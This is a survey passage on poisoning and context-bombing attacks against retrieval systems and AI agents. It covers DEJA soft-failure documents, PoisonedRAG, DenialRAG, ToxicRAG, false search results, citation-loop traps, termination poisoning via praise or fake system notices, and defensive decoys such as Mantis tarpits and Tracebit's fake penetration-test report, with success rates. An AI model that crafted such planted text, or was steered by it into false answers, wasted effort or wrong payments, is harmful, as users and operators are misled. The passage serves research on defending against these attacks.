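The HotpotQA results may overstate how well the attack works elsewhere. With no planted text, the system failed to answer 43% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 13% on each of the other collections. Suo and colleagues removed the unanswered questions before the attack, but the system may have been close to leaving many of the others unanswered too.

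MutedRAG's success rose slightly as the system retrieved more documents per question, even though this added more genuine text to the context. Dilution was a problem for Tracebit, but its agents had already worked through tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a RAG system gives the model only a question and some passages. MutedRAG is fairly easy to detect because its text changes subject abruptly, which a language model scores as unnatural.

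### Evasive answers instead of refusals

An operator may investigate a system that refuses ordinary questions. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, therefore designed planted text that makes the model give a fluent but useless answer, which they call a soft failure. For example, if a user asks an assistant which account to pay for electricity, and a planted document claims that the supplier's records disagree, the assistant might describe the supposed disagreement and recommend checking several sources without giving the account number.

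The DEJA attack uses a language model to write the planted document. The model picks one of six kinds of excuse, such as conflicting sources, confidentiality rules or missing details about the user. A second model rates the usefulness of the resulting answer from 1 to 5, and the software revises the document until the rating is close to 3. Zhang and colleagues counted ratings from 2.0 to 3.5 as soft failures and anything below 2.0 as a refusal.

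The researchers used only questions for which the system's answers had been rated at least 4 before the attack. They also let the system retrieve one extra document, so that the planted one wouldn't displace a genuine one. The information needed for a good answer was therefore still in the context. In one example, the poisoned answer mentioned the correct location, Bass Lake, among made-up alternatives, and the rating fell from 5.0 to 2.8.

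In the main tests, DEJA caused soft failures on about 80–98% of questions with Llama 2 and Mistral, small models from 2023. Fewer than 15% of answers were refusals. The soft-failure rate was lower for two newer Qwen models (41–77%), but Llama 3, from 2024, still reached 79–100%.

DEJA's documents also worked on models they weren't made for. Documents written for Llama 2 caused soft failures on 67% of questions with GPT-4.1 mini, 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shafran and colleagues' blockers transferred much less well between models. The studies measured success differently, but a plausible explanation is that the blockers are strings of tokens tuned to one model, while DEJA's documents give reasons for caution that any model can interpret.

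These rates depend on a model's judgement of what counts as a useful answer. When Zhang and colleagues had four models rate the answers in one setting, the soft-failure rate ranged from 81% to 91%. Four graduate students also rated a sample of answers, and their overall rates were within 2.5 percentage points of the automatic ones.

Soft failures are harder to detect than MutedRAG's refusals. The planted documents are fluent, and on a set of financial questions the checking model scored them as more natural than the genuine documents. Zhang and colleagues tested only question answering, but an agent could copy an evasive answer into its notes and continue, whereas a refusal may halt the task where someone can see it.

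DEJA also relies partly on deception. The planted document describes a confidentiality rule or a conflict between sources that doesn't exist, and the model becomes cautious because it treats the description as true.

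## Text that makes the agent believe something false

Saying that a model "believes" a false statement is shorthand for saying that it answers or acts as though the statement were true.

### Why models accept what they read

A model can draw a fact from the text in its context or from its parametric knowledge, which it acquired in training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Parametric knowledge goes out of date, and models tend to fill the gaps in it with invented answers, or hallucinations. Developers use RAG to reduce both problems, but it only works if the model uses the retrieved text over its parametric knowledge when the two differ. For example, an assistant with this year's electricity price list in its context should quote a price from that list, even if it learned last year's price in training.

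Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, describe a Grounding Paradox: deferring to outside sources reduces hallucinations but leaves the model vulnerable to planted text. They note that models can detect inconsistencies in tool results when prompted to, but that training mostly discourages them from disputing what they read. Operators' prompts often discourage this too. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their attack on systems whose prompt told the model to answer from the supplied documents and to say "I don't know" if they didn't contain the answer, so a model that followed the prompt would repeat a planted answer.

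Studies differ widely on how often models defer to text that contradicts what they remember. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped one name for another in a passage, and the models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave models a fluent passage that supported a wrong answer, and the models followed it 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares these results and attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. So when a model already knows the answer, an adversary probably does better to write a coherent supporting passage than to change one word.

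According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on memory for well-known facts and on the context when they are less sure. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context persuaded models least on disputed facts and facts that change over time, although one might expect models to accept corrections most readily on the latter. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted the outcome better than its popularity did.

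Even a strong model can get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly if the context contradicts the right answer. *Three Regimes* cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2 answered 89.2% of questions correctly from its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the context contained a highly plausible contradiction.

Documents can also conflict with each other, as when the retriever returns a planted passage alongside genuine ones. Models then tend to favor the passage that matches their own knowledge, but a large number of passages can override this preference. In one study that *Three Regimes* cites, models with 50 to 100 passages in their context answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

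*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the context conflicts with a model's memory, some heads seem to increase the model's reliance on the context and others its reliance on memory. The heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one of them may not reliably make the model rely less on the context.

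### PoisonedRAG

PoisonedRAG (2024) made knowledge poisoning a research subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a system wrongly answering that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. They planted five texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts from the Natural Questions benchmark, and the system gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. Five other attacks each succeeded on fewer than 70%.

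Zou and colleagues summarise their results as a 90% success rate. That figure applies to models of the time, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Five planted texts can also fill most of a short list of search results, so the model may have had little genuine material to compare with them.

### False search results

Zhan and colleagues tested agents that call a search tool, using a harness they named POTEMKIN. It intercepts each tool result and alters it before the agent reads it. The searches use saved results, so every agent gets the same material. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the false passages, and none of the tested agents used a Gemini model, which avoided the risk of a model recognising its own writing.

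The researchers took 150 real-world claims from a fact-checking dataset and asked each agent to judge them. Every search returned ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. They call these contamination rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and measure the damage with a drift rate:

DR = E[ 1(r ≠ y) | r ≠ ⊥ ]

Here r is the agent's verdict, y is the correct one, and ⊥ means the agent declined to judge. 1(r ≠ y) is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and E is the average. If an agent declines to judge 20 of 100 claims and gets 40 of the other 80 wrong, its drift rate is 50%. Leaving out abstentions separates false belief from doubt, but it also means an agent can abstain on most claims and still have a high drift rate.

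With clean search results, the five agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. One false passage among the ten results raised this to 40.2%, three raised it to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, when the other nine were still genuine. Qwen2.5 raised the 40.2% rate because it was wrong 71.1% of the time, while the other four agents ranged from 29% to 37%.

In one run, GPT-4o had to judge a claim that New Zealand's 2020 abortion law permits "controversial" methods. The dataset marks this claim as false. According to a planted result, the law had removed abortion from the criminal code and prohibited no particular procedure. The result didn't mention controversial methods, but GPT-4o inferred that the law permitted them, judged the claim true and reported high confidence.

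Zhan and colleagues also varied the style of the false passages. A neutral style like that of a news agency misled the agents most, with a drift rate of 54.8%. Formal, citation-heavy prose, which the researchers had expected to be the most misleading, produced a rate of 42.4%, and informal, hedged rumours produced 36.9%. The researchers suggest that models learn to discount text that is obviously meant to persuade, but they didn't test this explanation.

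Another experiment compared hedged claims ("results suggest") with confident ones ("results prove"). Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of the true claims that were hedged and 6.8% of those that were confident, so an adversary might discredit a true statement by making it sound tentative. But the difference could easily be chance, since there were only about ten errors against five across all the agents, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek account for the whole increase.

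All five models in these experiments date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues later ran the 50% contamination test on five newer ones, and four of the newer models have a predecessor in the original group:

| Developer | 2024 model | Drift rate | Newer model | Drift rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 58.0% | GPT-5.2 | 39.1% |
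| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 66.2% | DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% |

The average fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. Each newer model judged at most 100 claims, which leaves a margin of about ten percentage points either way, so a small improvement like Claude's may not be real. The general decline probably is. Even so, the average newer agent got two in five of its verdicts wrong when half of the search results were false. (The same paper tests traps that waste an agent's effort, where the newer models did no better.)

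These agents could check a claim only against search results that the harness controlled. An agent on the open web could consult other sites, which would be harder for an adversary to falsify all at once.

### Naming the right answer and denying it

An attacker who can plant only one document must decide whether to mention the correct answer. Most earlier attacks avoided it or treated it indirectly, because mentioning it might remind the model of what it knows. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) instead plants a passage of at most 100 words that states the wrong answer, names the right one as a common mistake and explains how the mistake supposedly arose. For a question about the number of episodes in a season of the television series *Chicago Fire*, the passage gives 24 instead of the correct 23, and claims that older summaries counted a two-part finale as one episode.

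Zhurekbay and colleagues compared DenialRAG with four other single-document attacks on eight models. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets, and the system had answered every question correctly before the attack. The table shows the success rates for four of the models, averaged over the three datasets.

| Attack | How it presents the wrong answer | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
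|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (one text) | As a plain fact | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% |
| AuthChain | With invented expert support | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| PIA-direct | In a direct, instruction-like injection | 49% | 45% | 94% | 55% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | As newer information | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% |
| DenialRAG | As the correction of a mistake | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% |

DenialRAG averaged 83.5% on the four cheaper models in the study and 53.2% on the four more capable ones. GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks. GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2, but the amount varied widely by attack.

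CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, remained the most effective on GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues think this is because it calls the right answer outdated instead of wrong. A capable model can check a denial against its memory, but it can't tell from memory whether something has changed since training. The explanation is plausible, although it seems to conflict with the finding that models resist persuasion most on changeable facts. Both could be true if claims of an update work best on facts that the model had no reason to expect to change.

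These rates may be too high, because an attack counts as successful whenever the reply contains the wrong answer, even if the reply mentions that answer only to reject it. This would mostly affect models that discuss conflicting sources at length.

Zhurekbay and colleagues removed or altered one element of the passage at a time and tested each version on four models to see how much each element contributed to the attack. The full passage succeeded 75% of the time on average. Without any denial, the rate fell to 58%. A one-sentence denial with no story behind it succeeded 71% of the time, but a correction that avoided naming the right answer succeeded only 67% of the time. Naming the right answer therefore seems to help the attack, which contradicts the assumption behind earlier designs.

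Adding genuine documents to the context did little to weaken the effect of the planted one. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers always included the planted passage and increased the total number of passages from one to 20. The attack's success rate rose from 87% to 93% on Mistral and fell from 86% to 83% on Llama. Both models are small, and a larger one might make better use of the extra evidence.

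Tests of five defences on six of the models suggest that a model can repeat a planted answer even when it has the information to reject it. One defence has the model reconcile the documents with its own knowledge before answering. On GPT-5.2, this cut DenialRAG's success rate from 62–77%, depending on the dataset, to 8%. GPT-5.2 evidently had the information to reject most of the planted answers, but used it only when the system made it compare. With the same defence, DenialRAG still succeeded 75–86% of the time on Mistral 7B. Instructions to be sceptical also helped GPT-5.2 far more than Mistral, and rewording the user's question before retrieval had little effect on most models. A method that answers from separate groups of passages and then takes a vote gave more consistent protection, with attack success rates of 3–42% across the six models.

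ToxicRAG takes the idea of an update further. Its planted document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it and lists institutions as endorsing the new one. In one example, the document says that newly discovered studio records corrected the cast list of a 1995 film. The model accepted this false correction to the record, even though the cast of an old film can't change.

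Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61–91% on four small models. They had a language model judge whether each reply adopted the false claim, and its judgements agreed well with those of three researchers. Such attacks therefore probably don't succeed only by counting replies that mention a claim and reject it. However, the test conditions favoured the attacker, because for Natural Questions the system searched fewer than 130 genuine passages instead of the full 2.7 million. Each result also comes from a single run.

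ToxicRAG also shows that a high search ranking isn't enough for an attack to succeed. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 90% of questions in the PoisonedRAG runs, but the attack succeeded on only 30–46% of them. In the ToxicRAG runs, a planted document ranked first for 47% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 86–91%. The document's wording seems to account for much of the difference, although the attacks may have been tested on different samples of questions.

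### Accurate passages that mislead

Epistemic Bias Injection is an attack that uses accurate but one-sided passages instead of false statements. Wu and Saxena illustrate it with a question about whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The normal answer describes an established safety record, while the answer skewed by the attack still calls the vaccine generally safe but gives prominence to some experts' concerns about side effects.

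To measure the shift, they place each passage on a scale between two opposing views. They take several passages that argue different positions on the same question, convert them into vectors, and find the direction u along which the vectors differ most. A passage d with the vector E(d) then has the polarization score

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Passages at opposite ends of the scale tend to take opposite sides. On a sample of 350 passages, the scores closely matched GPT-5.2's ratings of how strongly each passage supported or opposed its question. The attack starts from the most extreme passage and uses a language model to write up to ten more with the same stance but different evidence and wording.

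Wu and Saxena tested the attack on 452 controversial questions with a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. Adding up to ten planted passages per question cut the share of relevant genuine pages that reached the top five results by as much as 98%. The answers of all three models tested (Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1) moved towards the planted side by similar amounts, even though the prompt told the models to think critically. That instruction is little help because the passages contain no obvious error and the missing views aren't in the model's context.

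It is less certain that every planted passage was accurate. An automated fact-checker could judge only about 30% of their sentences. Of those, it rated 73–79% as supported, compared with 63% for the genuine passages. The planted text therefore passes the check at least as well as genuine text, which is enough for an adversary but doesn't prove that each sentence is true.

The attack had less effect on two other datasets with narrower questions, because it's hard to write an accurate passage that leads an agent away from a settled answer. For example, planted reviews could mislead an agent choosing an electricity supplier by giving only true complaints about every company but one, but accurate text couldn't mislead an agent looking up an amount due, because it can only give the right amount.

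### From a false belief to a wrong payment

The tests of planted claims described so far end in a verdict or an answer that a person can still question. The bill-paying agent acts on what it reads, so if the account number on the electricity bill has been altered, the agent can send the money to the wrong party before anyone questions the number.

GPT-5.2 could reject planted answers about television series and films because it had learned the correct answers in training, but it is unlikely to have learned the account number of a local electricity company. The adversary therefore only needs to plant a number in the right format, without a supporting story or a denial. The success rates for public facts may understate the risk for private details such as account numbers, although none of these experiments tested payments.

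A conflict arises only if the context also contains a different account number, perhaps from last month's bill or a note in the agent's memory. The adversary could then plant an explanation for the difference, as DenialRAG and CorruptRAG-AK do. Companies sometimes change banks, so a notice that the old account has closed is more believable than a new cast list for an old film. To tell a real notice from a planted one, the agent needs a record that the adversary couldn't have altered, but it can't identify such a record from the text of the documents alone.

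## Text that wastes the agent's effort or steers it away

The bill-paying agent can read the right account number and still fail to pay, for example because a line on the bill claims that three earlier bills need confirming first. Planted text like this affects where an agent looks next and when it ends its task.

### Choosing the next step and deciding to stop

At each round of its loop, the model picks its next action based on clues in the context, such as file names, links, references and error messages. It usually hasn't seen what a link leads to when it decides to follow it. An adversary can therefore use an attractive file name to influence the search before the agent has anything to check the name against.

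*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of deciding that an agent has finished. Some harnesses ask the model whether the task is complete. Others end the loop when the model gives a final answer or stops requesting tools. A third group uses an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval. Xu and colleagues report that most production systems use the first two methods, which both depend on the model's reading of a context that may contain planted text. A harness can also end the loop after a fixed time or number of steps, which limits the waste but may leave the task unfinished.

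Planted text can corrupt these decisions in several ways:

- A false lead directs the agent to something worthless, such as a decoy login page.
- A loop brings the agent back to a place it has already visited.
- An impossible subtask gives it work that it can't complete, such as recovering a password from too little information.
- A false sign of incompleteness makes finished work look unfinished.

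The opposite is also possible, because a false sign of danger or success can make an agent leave too early.

### Fake papers in a citation network

Zhan and colleagues tested loops with the harness they had used to plant false search results. They asked agents to write literature reviews, for example on the most influential papers about the Adam optimizer, a method for training neural networks. The agents could make up to ten tool calls per task to search for papers, open them and list their references. The researchers added fake papers to a collection of 9,878 real ones. The fake papers' references led only to other fake papers and eventually back to the first.

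They measured how often agents opened a fake paper, and how much effort it cost them:

ER = E[ 1(∃t : sₜ ∈ P) ]

BW = |{t : sₜ ∈ P}| / |{t : sₜ ∈ V ∪ P}|

Here sₜ is the paper the agent visits at step t, P is the set of fake papers, and V is the set of genuine ones. The entry rate ER is the share of runs in which the agent visits at least one fake paper. The step-budget waste BW is the share of a run's visits that go to fake papers. In one run, Qwen2.5 visited fake papers three times and a genuine paper once, so BW was 75%.

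| Model | Entry rate, all runs | Entry rate, runs that followed references | Waste in trapped runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 99.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3% | 50.9% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.7% | 95.6% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6% | 87.5% | 98.0% |

Zhan and colleagues treat Llama 3 as untested rather than robust, even though its 5.6% looks like the best result, because it rarely used the tools. It opened a paper and followed its references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of them. Claude's low rate has partly the same cause, because it followed references in only a quarter of its runs and entered the trap in half of those. In the runs the researchers inspected, Claude also often noted that expected papers were missing and relied on its existing knowledge. DeepSeek expressed doubts too, but kept following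 the fake references.

The entry rate is a harsh measure because it counts any run in which the agent opens even one fake paper, and a convincing title gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Agents still opened some fake papers that came from invented venues and had obvious anomalies, though the average entry rate fell from 55% to 26%. GPT-4o opened at least one of these in 52% of runs.

Agents revisited fake papers two or more times in only 0.9% of runs, although the paper's abstract describes a collapse into infinite loops. More often they trusted a fake paper without looping (27%), or went round once and then ran out of budget (31%). Most of the damage in this test came from false leads, and the length of the loop made almost no difference to how much effort was wasted. Agents had only ten tool calls, which left little room for long loops, so a larger budget might produce more real ones.

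### Whether resisting false claims also protects against traps

Zhan and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to false claims doesn't predict its resistance to these traps. They trained a statistical model to predict, from the features of a run, whether false search results would mislead the agent. When they used it to predict whether the agent would enter a trap, it scored 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on the traps and tested on false search results scored 0.58.

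These scores suggest that the two attacks succeed for different reasons, but they don't show that a model's vulnerability to one is unrelated to its vulnerability to the other. Excluding Llama 3, Claude had the lowest rate on both tests and Qwen2.5 the highest. The scores give little support to the paper's claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other.

The retest on five models from 2025 and 2026 is better evidence that the two abilities can improve separately. False search results misled these models less often than the older ones, but they still entered the trap in 72.7% of runs on average, the same as the older models excluding Llama 3. GPT-5.2 entered in 51% of runs, far fewer than GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered in 58%, more than twice the older Claude's rate, perhaps because it uses tools more. Fake papers made up less than 20% of visits for both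 GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 57% for Qwen3.5, so an agent that often enters a trap may still leave it quickly.

### False leads in security challenges

A literature review has no single correct result, so it is hard to tell whether a detour ruined the work. In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) used tasks with a definite answer. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string, the flag. They built 11 vulnerable websites and gave them to agents running on six models. They then added one trap at a time to a site's pages without changing the vulnerability or the route to the flag. The traps included links to decoy administration pages, mentions of fake files and false confirmations of success. Some gave the agent an instruction, while others only added misleading evidence.

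Without traps, the agents found 41% of the flags. The researchers reported trap results only for the five most-solved challenges and the strongest models, because a failure can't be attributed to a trap if the agent couldn't have solved the challenge anyway.

The most consistent effect was extra work. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens, while a successful run without a trap usually took only 10 to 30 turns. In one case, a false error page added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma-4 31B normally solved in about ten, although it still found the flag every time. These figures cover only successful runs, so they leave out the agents that wasted the most effort and failed.

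The effect on success varied much more. Gemma lost almost none of its solves, while GPT-OSS 120B lost roughly half to two-thirds to traps that redirected it towards a decoy goal or a tempting file. GPT-5 also lost some, although Golinelli and colleagues tested it only on the five traps that had done the most damage to the other models.

The researchers recorded each visit to a decoy, which allowed them to compare the agents that followed a false lead with those that didn't:

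| Model | Runs that followed a decoy | Success after following it | Success without following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often without doing worse as a result. GPT-OSS followed them less often but stayed on them for a median of about 14 steps, compared with roughly 4 for the other two models. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that leaving a trap matters more than avoiding it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that following decoys caused the failures, since an agent already struggling may be more likely to try one.

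The researchers ran only five trials for each combination of model, challenge and trap, and didn't report significance tests. They also didn't test harmless additions to the pages, so some of the extra effort could come from the added text itself. They expect this effect to be small because the traps were short.

The agents in this study were benign, but an adversary could also use similar false leads to protect an attack in progress. For example, a forged log entry marking an incident as resolved might lead a security agent to close its investigation, even if the entry contains no instruction to do so.

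### Making a finished task look unfinished

Xu and colleagues studied planted text that affects an agent's decision to stop, which they call termination poisoning. The adversary puts the text in a web page, document or shared tool that the agent uses, and can't see or change it once the run begins.

They wrote ten kinds of planted text. Some misrepresented the agent's progress, such as by claiming it had covered only part of the material. Others imitated a system notice, appealed to the effort already spent or described tasks with circular dependencies. Another kind praised the agent's work and encouraged it to continue. Many of these are prompt injections in the narrow sense because they tell the agent to do something. A false progress figure can work without an instruction, since an agent that accepts it has a reason to continue.

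The researchers tested the texts on agents running on eight models, using 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools. They measured the effect as the step amplification factor:

SAF = T′ / T

T is the number of steps the agent normally takes, and T′ is the number it takes with the planted text. If an agent normally takes four steps and takes ten under attack, the factor is 2.5.

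The average across all models and texts was 2.33. Praise had the most effect (2.71), followed by the imitated system notices (2.56), while circular dependencies had the least (1.99). It may be easier for a model to recognise an impossible task than to dismiss praise, although Xu and colleagues didn't test this.

The paper gives conflicting results on which models resist best. Its text lists GPT-4o as the most vulnerable, with a factor of 3.06, and Gemini 3 Pro as the most resistant, with 1.72. In its detailed results, GPT-4o mini is the most vulnerable, with 3.50, and GLM-5 the most resistant, with 1.31. The overall average is the same in both, but the ranking of individual models is unreliable.

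Tasks with a checkable answer were generally harder to prolong. The imitated system notices multiplied the steps by 3.58 on technology questions but only by 1.68 on mathematics, where the agent can verify its result. History questions were the most vulnerable, perhaps because an agent can always look for one more source. Our bill-paying agent should have some protection because it can confirm whether a payment has gone through, but it could still spend a long time checking documents before it pays.

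LoopTrap, the researchers' automated attack, adapts the text to the target. It first profiles the agent in eight runs on simple questions, checking, for instance, whether it defers to authority or tends to recheck its work. A language model then writes text to exploit the tendency found, and learns from earlier successes and failures. LoopTrap raised the average factor to 3.57, with a peak of 25, and agents used 3.93 times as many tokens overall.

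These delays are long, but an average of 3.57 is well short of the endless loop that the researchers define as the adversary's goal. Software also simulated the tools, generating plausible results instead of contacting real websites, which made the runs easier to compare. Xu and colleagues measured only steps and tokens, so the results don't show whether the agents' answers got worse.

### Decoys that hold an attacker

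Defenders can use the same weaknesses against an attacking agent. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a defence system that combines decoy services with prompt injection. One decoy is a file server that accepts anonymous logins. When an agent breaks in, Mantis adds hidden text to the server's reply to direct the agent to a "tarpit", a fake file system with no end.

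Each time the agent opens a folder in the tarpit, Mantis creates new folders inside it, with names that suggest backups or security certificates. It also repeats an instruction to keep searching for the data needed to complete the attack. Mantis can list thousands of folders at once, which fills the model's context and raises the attacker's bill. A person would probably notice that something was wrong, but Pasquini and colleagues never saw an agent turn back. Filling the tarpit with large files worked less well, because the agent had to leave the server to read them and sometimes moved on to another task.

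Mantis injects text only after an agent has exploited a decoy. Pasquini and colleagues found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress, and that presenting an instruction as the next step of the attack worked better than telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. This fits the later LoopTrap result that encouragement prolongs runs more than most other planted text.

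The researchers report that Mantis was over 95% effective. They counted a defense as successful only if the attack failed and the defender's planned sabotage worked. The sabotage was either the tarpit or a counterattack in which the agent runs a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. The counterattack raises legal problems that the tarpit largely avoids. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the finding that no agent escaped the tarpit may not hold for current models.

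Mantis relies mainly on orders, but it can also plant a false lead by giving a decoy a hidden note that claims the service has a particular weakness. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be prompt injection, because the note isn't meant as an instruction.

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes 15 techniques, most of which don't use prompt injection. They exploit models' biases, limited memory and way of splitting text into tokens. Some hide valuable resources through misdirection, others reveal that an intruder is an AI agent, and others trap the agent in loops. The researchers protected all 11 capture-the-flag (CTF) machines in their test and released a tool that inserts the defenses automatically. But CTF machines are puzzles with a known solution, and a company's network offers an attacker many more routes.

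### Tracebit's October 2026 test

Tracebit tested deception in an AWS account, a larger and more realistic setting than a single CTF machine. Each agent began with few privileges and had two hours to complete up to nine objectives, which involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges.

Several of the nine techniques keep the agent busy. Staged encryption gives it a real code-breaking job, and a slow recovery service makes it wait and retry. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a fuller version of the results, lists others, such as request pacing and lossy password recovery, that seem from their names to have the same purpose. GLM 5.3, caught in another of these traps, wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." Grandstanding has a different aim, which is to get the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

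Tracebit ran seven models with no added techniques, with each of nine techniques alone, and with all nine together. It completed 773 runs, about ten per combination.

| Result | Baseline | All nine techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that did so within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
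| Model cost per objective (six models) | $1.33 | $31.10 |

In October, Tracebit excluded runs that ended in a refusal, a provider's block or a technical failure, whereas its July test had measured how well forbidden text provoked refusals. The fall from 70 successful runs to 13 therefore measures how well the traps misled or delayed agents that didn't refuse. The October baseline also contained ordinary canaries, so the presence of decoys alone can't explain the difference, as it might have in July.

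The cost per objective rose 23-fold mainly because the agents completed so few objectives. Model spending per run rose only 1.6- to 3.9-fold, depending on the model. An attacker with a large budget could afford that and also run many agents in parallel.

A delay also has limited value if the attack still succeeds. Staged encryption increased GLM's average time to its first objective from 4 minutes to 31, but GLM reached an objective in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes help only if a defender sees the canary's alert and responds in time. Tracebit considers steering agents away from their objectives more important than wasting their time, and in its November post about the test range it separates techniques that stop an agent from those that only slow it down.

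### The fake penetration-test report

One of the nine techniques, a fake penetration test report, steered agents away almost completely without trapping them. A real report of this kind describes what testers found in an authorised attack that an organisation commissioned to find its own weaknesses. The fake one Tracebit planted labelled real targets in the account as canaries.

A stealthy attacker has good reason to take that label seriously, because touching a canary alerts the defender. An agent that believes the report will avoid the targets that would have let it succeed, and if it finds nothing else worth attacking, it may conclude that it has finished. The defender, who is the adversary here, doesn't have to give the agent an order, because the false claim about the account leads the agent to avoid it out of caution.

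With the fake report alone, GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in a total of 2 of 40 runs, down from 39. Some agents accepted the warnings and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. Adding the other eight techniques brought the total to 0, so the report accounts for nearly all of the combined effect on these models.

These were also the four models that the combined techniques stopped completely. The 2-in-40 result therefore comes from the most susceptible models in the test, and the report may have worked less well on the other three.

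An ordinary decoy, such as a fake password, leads an attacker to something worthless, but a report that labels real targets as fake reveals their names. An agent that doesn't believe the report can use it as a list of places to attack. The defender's own staff or agents might also believe the report and treat an important resource as a decoy. Tracebit's figures cover only attackers, so they don't show how often defenders would make this mistake.

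### Whether more capable agents resist

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs against all nine techniques. Opus did so in 3 of 10 and GLM in 2 of 10, while the other four models never did. Tracebit reports that more capable models are harder to deceive and expects its findings to enter models' training data soon, so it plans to keep testing and changing the traps.

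Astra resisted only partially. Its average run took 81 minutes instead of 9, cost $21.77 instead of $5.55, and completed 1.1 objectives instead of 2.4. Ten runs are too few for a precise estimate, since 8 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

Skill at attacking doesn't seem to be enough for a model to resist deception. Every model in Tracebit's test reached an objective in all or nearly all of its baseline runs, including the four that the traps stopped completely. Golinelli and colleagues suggest that models better at solving challenges without traps are also more robust to them, but their results are mixed. DeepSeek found 24 of 55 flags without traps and GPT-OSS found 23, but GPT-OSS lost far more of its solves when the researchers added traps.

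Tracebit argues that it will be very hard to train a model that attacks effectively but doesn't fall for deception, because an attacker has to explore and follow promising leads. This seems right about why agents enter traps, but it is a less convincing reason to expect them to stay there. DeepSeek followed more decoys than any other model in the AgentLSD tests and usually still found the flag. If an agent learns to abandon unproductive leads, it can keep exploring, and traps that only waste effort should waste less of it. Learning this may help less against the fake report, which gives the agent a reason to leave real targets alone, because an agent that does so never finds out that the report was wrong.

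## How context bombing differs from prompt injection

Context bombing is a kind of prompt injection if prompt injection is defined broadly as any unwanted influence from untrusted text, but the two partly overlap if the definition is narrower and requires an instruction that the model obeys.

### Where the definitions come from

Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022. A day earlier, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside had posted examples of OpenAI's GPT-3 abandoning a translation because the text he gave it contained a different instruction. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this to SQL injection. In both attacks, a program combines its own trusted text with untrusted text and sends both as one string. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the untrusted text separately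 so that the database never runs the untrusted text.

Willison hoped for a language model with the same separation. One GPT-3 model already accepted its instruction and input separately, but it still followed orders in the input. By April 2023, he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to achieve with the model designs of the time.

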